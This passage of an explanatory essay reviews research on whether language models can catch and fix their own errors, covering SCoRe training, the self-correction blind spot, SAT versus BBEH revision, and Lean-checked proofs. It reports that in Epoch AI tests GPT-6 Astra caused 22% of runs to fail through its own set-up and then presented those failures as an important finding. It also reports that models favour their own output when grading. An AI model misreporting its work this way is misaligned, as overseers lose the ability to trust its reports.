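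Another reported gain from self-correction came from poor initial instructions. In a writing task, the request for a revision explained the task better than the original request did. When Huang and colleagues gave the full instructions at the start, the first answers scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, so these figures don't describe current models. The point about correct answers still matters, because an experiment that reveals those answers measures what the model can do with outside help.

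### Training a model to revise

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024) showed that a model can learn to revise its answers well. Simpler training methods had failed. A model rewarded only for a correct second answer learned to give its best answer first and then leave it unchanged.

The SCoRe method trains a model in two stages. The first stage trains the model's second answer while keeping its first answer close to the original model's. The second stage rewards both answers, with a bonus for changing a wrong answer to a right one and a penalty for the reverse. An answer checker supplied the rewards during training, but the model received no feedback in the tests.

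They trained one Google model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on mathematics and another, Gemini 1.0 Pro, on programming. The table gives percentages of all test problems:

| | First answer correct | Second answer correct | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, before training | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Mathematics, after training | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| Programming, before training | 53.7 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
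| Programming, after training | 52.4 | 64.6 | 15.2 | 3.0 |

After training, the model got better at revising its answers. In mathematics, this was mainly because it changed only about 2% of its right answers to wrong ones, down from 30%. In programming, it was mainly because the model fixed more of its wrong answers.

Revision is also worthwhile only if it improves accuracy more than using the same computing time to produce several independent answers and take a vote. Kumar and colleagues compared the two methods. Voting on 32 independent solutions for each problem raised accuracy by 7.4%, while producing 16 solutions, revising each one and then voting raised it by 10.5%. They trained the models for only one round of revision, so the results don't show whether further rounds would help.

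### The blind spot

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because it doesn't use it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) separated these causes by planting the same error in two places. When the claim that 1 + 1 is 3 appears in the user's message, the model corrects it. When the model's own answer begins with that claim, the model ends the answer there without correcting it.

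Tsui defines the blind spot as 1 minus the ratio of the model's accuracy after its "own" error to its accuracy after the user's error. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 20% of its own has a blind spot of 1 − 20/80, or 75%. Across 14 open-source models and three sets of problems, from trivial sums to multi-step mathematics, the blind spot averaged 64.5%.

Tsui planted these errors, so the result doesn't estimate how often models miss their own errors in ordinary use. Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models then caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of these errors, and may have lacked the knowledge to recognise the rest.

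Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. With this prompt, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 57% to 90%, nearly matching that of DeepSeek-R1, a related reasoning model. Reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before they answer, had little or no blind spot in these tests.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. People usually polish an answer before sharing it, so collections of good answers contain few mistakes followed by corrections. In the five ordinary training collections Tsui examined, the typical answer contained no word such as "wait" or "however". In two large collections written by reasoning models, the typical answer contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of these two collections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

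### Which tasks reward a second look?

The most detailed measurements from 2026 come from *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), which compares self-correction across tasks. Five models revised their answers without outside feedback on six benchmarks, including logic puzzles, expert-level questions and word games.

One of them, SAT, asks for true or false values that satisfy every condition in a list. Take these three conditions:

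1. A or B is true.
2. A is false or C is true.
3. B is false or C is false.

If a model answers that A, B and C are all true, it can check these values against the conditions and find that the third condition fails. The failure also shows that it should change B or C, and making B false solves the puzzle. Checking a solution is always easy, even for a long list of conditions where finding one can be very hard.

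BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, includes many answers that are harder to check. The table compares SAT with the multiple-choice part of BBEH, as percentages of all questions:

| | SAT: wrong to right | SAT: right to wrong | BBEH: wrong to right | BBEH: right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.5 | 2.1 | 8.5 | 9.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 | 0 | 12.75 | 13.25 |
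| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5 | 0.4 | 7.0 | 3.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6 | 0.4 | 15.5 | 9.75 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 2.93 |

On SAT the models almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one, and Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 97% to 100%. On BBEH three of the five models introduced about as many errors as they corrected. Stav and colleagues also had two other language models rate how easy the answers in each part of BBEH were to verify. The models tended to gain more from revising on the parts with easier verification, with a rank correlation of 0.65.

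Some of the other gains are harder to interpret. On a set of expert-level multiple-choice questions, DeepSeek V3.1 rose from 13.5% to 20%. If the questions had five options, random guessing would score 20%, so the model might have improved just by dropping answers that were worse than chance. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. All five models are older than the leading models of late 2026.

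Noticing an error and fixing it are separate abilities. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 detected 82% of its errors and a Claude model only 10%, but both corrected 1.6 to 1.7 times as large a share of their errors as a stronger DeepSeek model did. Evidently, a model can replace a wrong answer without recognising that it is wrong. The paper suggests that stronger models make "deeper" errors, which is plausible because the problems they still get wrong are likely to be harder. Two models' correction rates therefore can't be compared directly unless the models made errors on similar problems.

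A model's check of its own work may be shallow. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports that earlier research found that small models detect arithmetic errors largely by matching digits, before they have finished the calculation internally. Such a check can catch a copying mistake, but it doesn't redo the calculation.

### Computer-checked proof

Mathematicians can write definitions, theorems and proofs in Lean, a language precise enough for a computer to verify every step. If a step doesn't follow, Lean rejects it, however convincing it sounds, and the writer has to try again. The undecidability results don't prevent this, because they limit the search for proofs, not the checking of a complete one.

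The largest example so far is the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, 2026) describes how staff at Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote a complete Lean version of about 43.1 million lines in 24 days.

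Formalizing the classification of finite simple groups in Lean exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing assumptions. In 34 places the team had to resolve a more notable departure from the published record. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important step in the classification. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they found a problem in a published argument for the theorem and used another route. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true even though the proof was wrong.

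A similar contrast appears in AI-written mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that by mid-November three of the papers without Lean code had been found to contain a sign error and had to be retracted.

 

Lean checks the formal proof of a formal statement. Someone still has to confirm that the statement means the same as the original theorem, and Xena recommends further tests when an AI system wrote the code. The formal proof can also differ from the written one. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the two versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and finds that they don't correspond. A successful check therefore doesn't show that the written argument is correct, just as the error in the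 group theory article didn't make its theorem false.

### Correction by another agent

Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate school mathematics problems for two rounds, which took nine responses per problem. Debate produced the correct answer on 83.0% of the problems, compared with 88.2% for a simple majority vote among nine independent responses.

A reviewer with a different task can do better. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) had one AI agent compare parts of the Lean proof with the original papers. Rather than only rereading the first agent's report, a second agent checked it against the proof and the papers and looked for anything the first had overlooked. This second pass corrected some of the reported differences, though Asher doesn't give an error rate.

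Models can also be biased towards their own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models were no less likely than less capable ones to favour their own output, and were sometimes more likely to.

A leading model also misjudged its own work in tests by the research group Epoch AI. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models in October on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Rechecking the same results could have revealed the mistake, but only if GPT-6 Astra had checked whether its own set-up caused the failures.

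In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on Epoch's work tasks, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In the October tests, Hong and colleagues had noted that models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that call for judgement. Axiom's agents were able to produce 43 million lines of correct proof because Lean rejected every faulty step. A research plan has no comparable checker, so a model working alone has to rely on its own judgement.

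### How do people compare?

Huang, Kumar, Tsui, Stav and their colleagues tested only models, so their results can't show whether people are better at catching their own errors. The history of mathematics shows that people can miss errors for a long time. Kempe's faulty proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years. The argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem contained an error that its author and reviewers missed.

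These cases don't give a rate of self-correction. Axiom's 34 notable departures amount to about one in every 440 pages, but they include only problems that survived until publication. Nobody counted the errors the mathematicians found and fixed in their drafts. The three retractions among OpenAI's papers aren't comparable to Axiom's figure, because Lean checked every step of the classification, while readers may have missed errors in the rest of OpenAI's papers.

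Epoch AI has a human baseline for Earthborne Rangers, a board game in which players can learn from one attempt to the next. In early tests, models improved little when they played repeatedly. Since GPT-6 Astra, leading models have scored above the median human on average. These scores compare how well people and models play, but they don't measure how many mistakes a player noticed, and a high score can come from a good first attempt.

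A fair comparison would give people and models the same problems, the same time for a second look and no feedback. It would count both the wrong answers they fixed and the right answers they made wrong. Researchers could test for a blind spot like the one Tsui describes by showing people their own earlier solutions, sometimes labelled as a stranger's. If the models had no tools, people would also need to work without notes or calculators. Even then, a result for logic puzzles might not carry over to proofreading or spreadsheets, where finding an error takes different skills.

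### Do the measured gaps look like diagonal limits?

The failures in these experiments come from the models' knowledge, training or judgement, not from the diagonal limits. A diagonal hard case changes whenever the learner does, but the questions in these experiments stay the same. Adding one word removes most of the blind spot Tsui found, and training removed most of the harm that revision did in Kumar's mathematics tests. A program could also solve every SAT puzzle by trying all combinations of true and false, or pass Huang's tests by storing the answers.

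The question "Will your final answer to this question be no?" has a diagonal form. Both "yes" and "no" are wrong, however long a model reflects before answering. The same is true for a person who has to answer yes or no.

Translating mathematics into Lean comes closer to a limit of this kind. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen prove that resolving every ambiguity in written mathematics is harder than the halting problem, so no program can translate every text faithfully. But this result concerns the worst case. The mistranslations they found in particular texts may have ordinary causes, and a better system or a careful reader could correct them.
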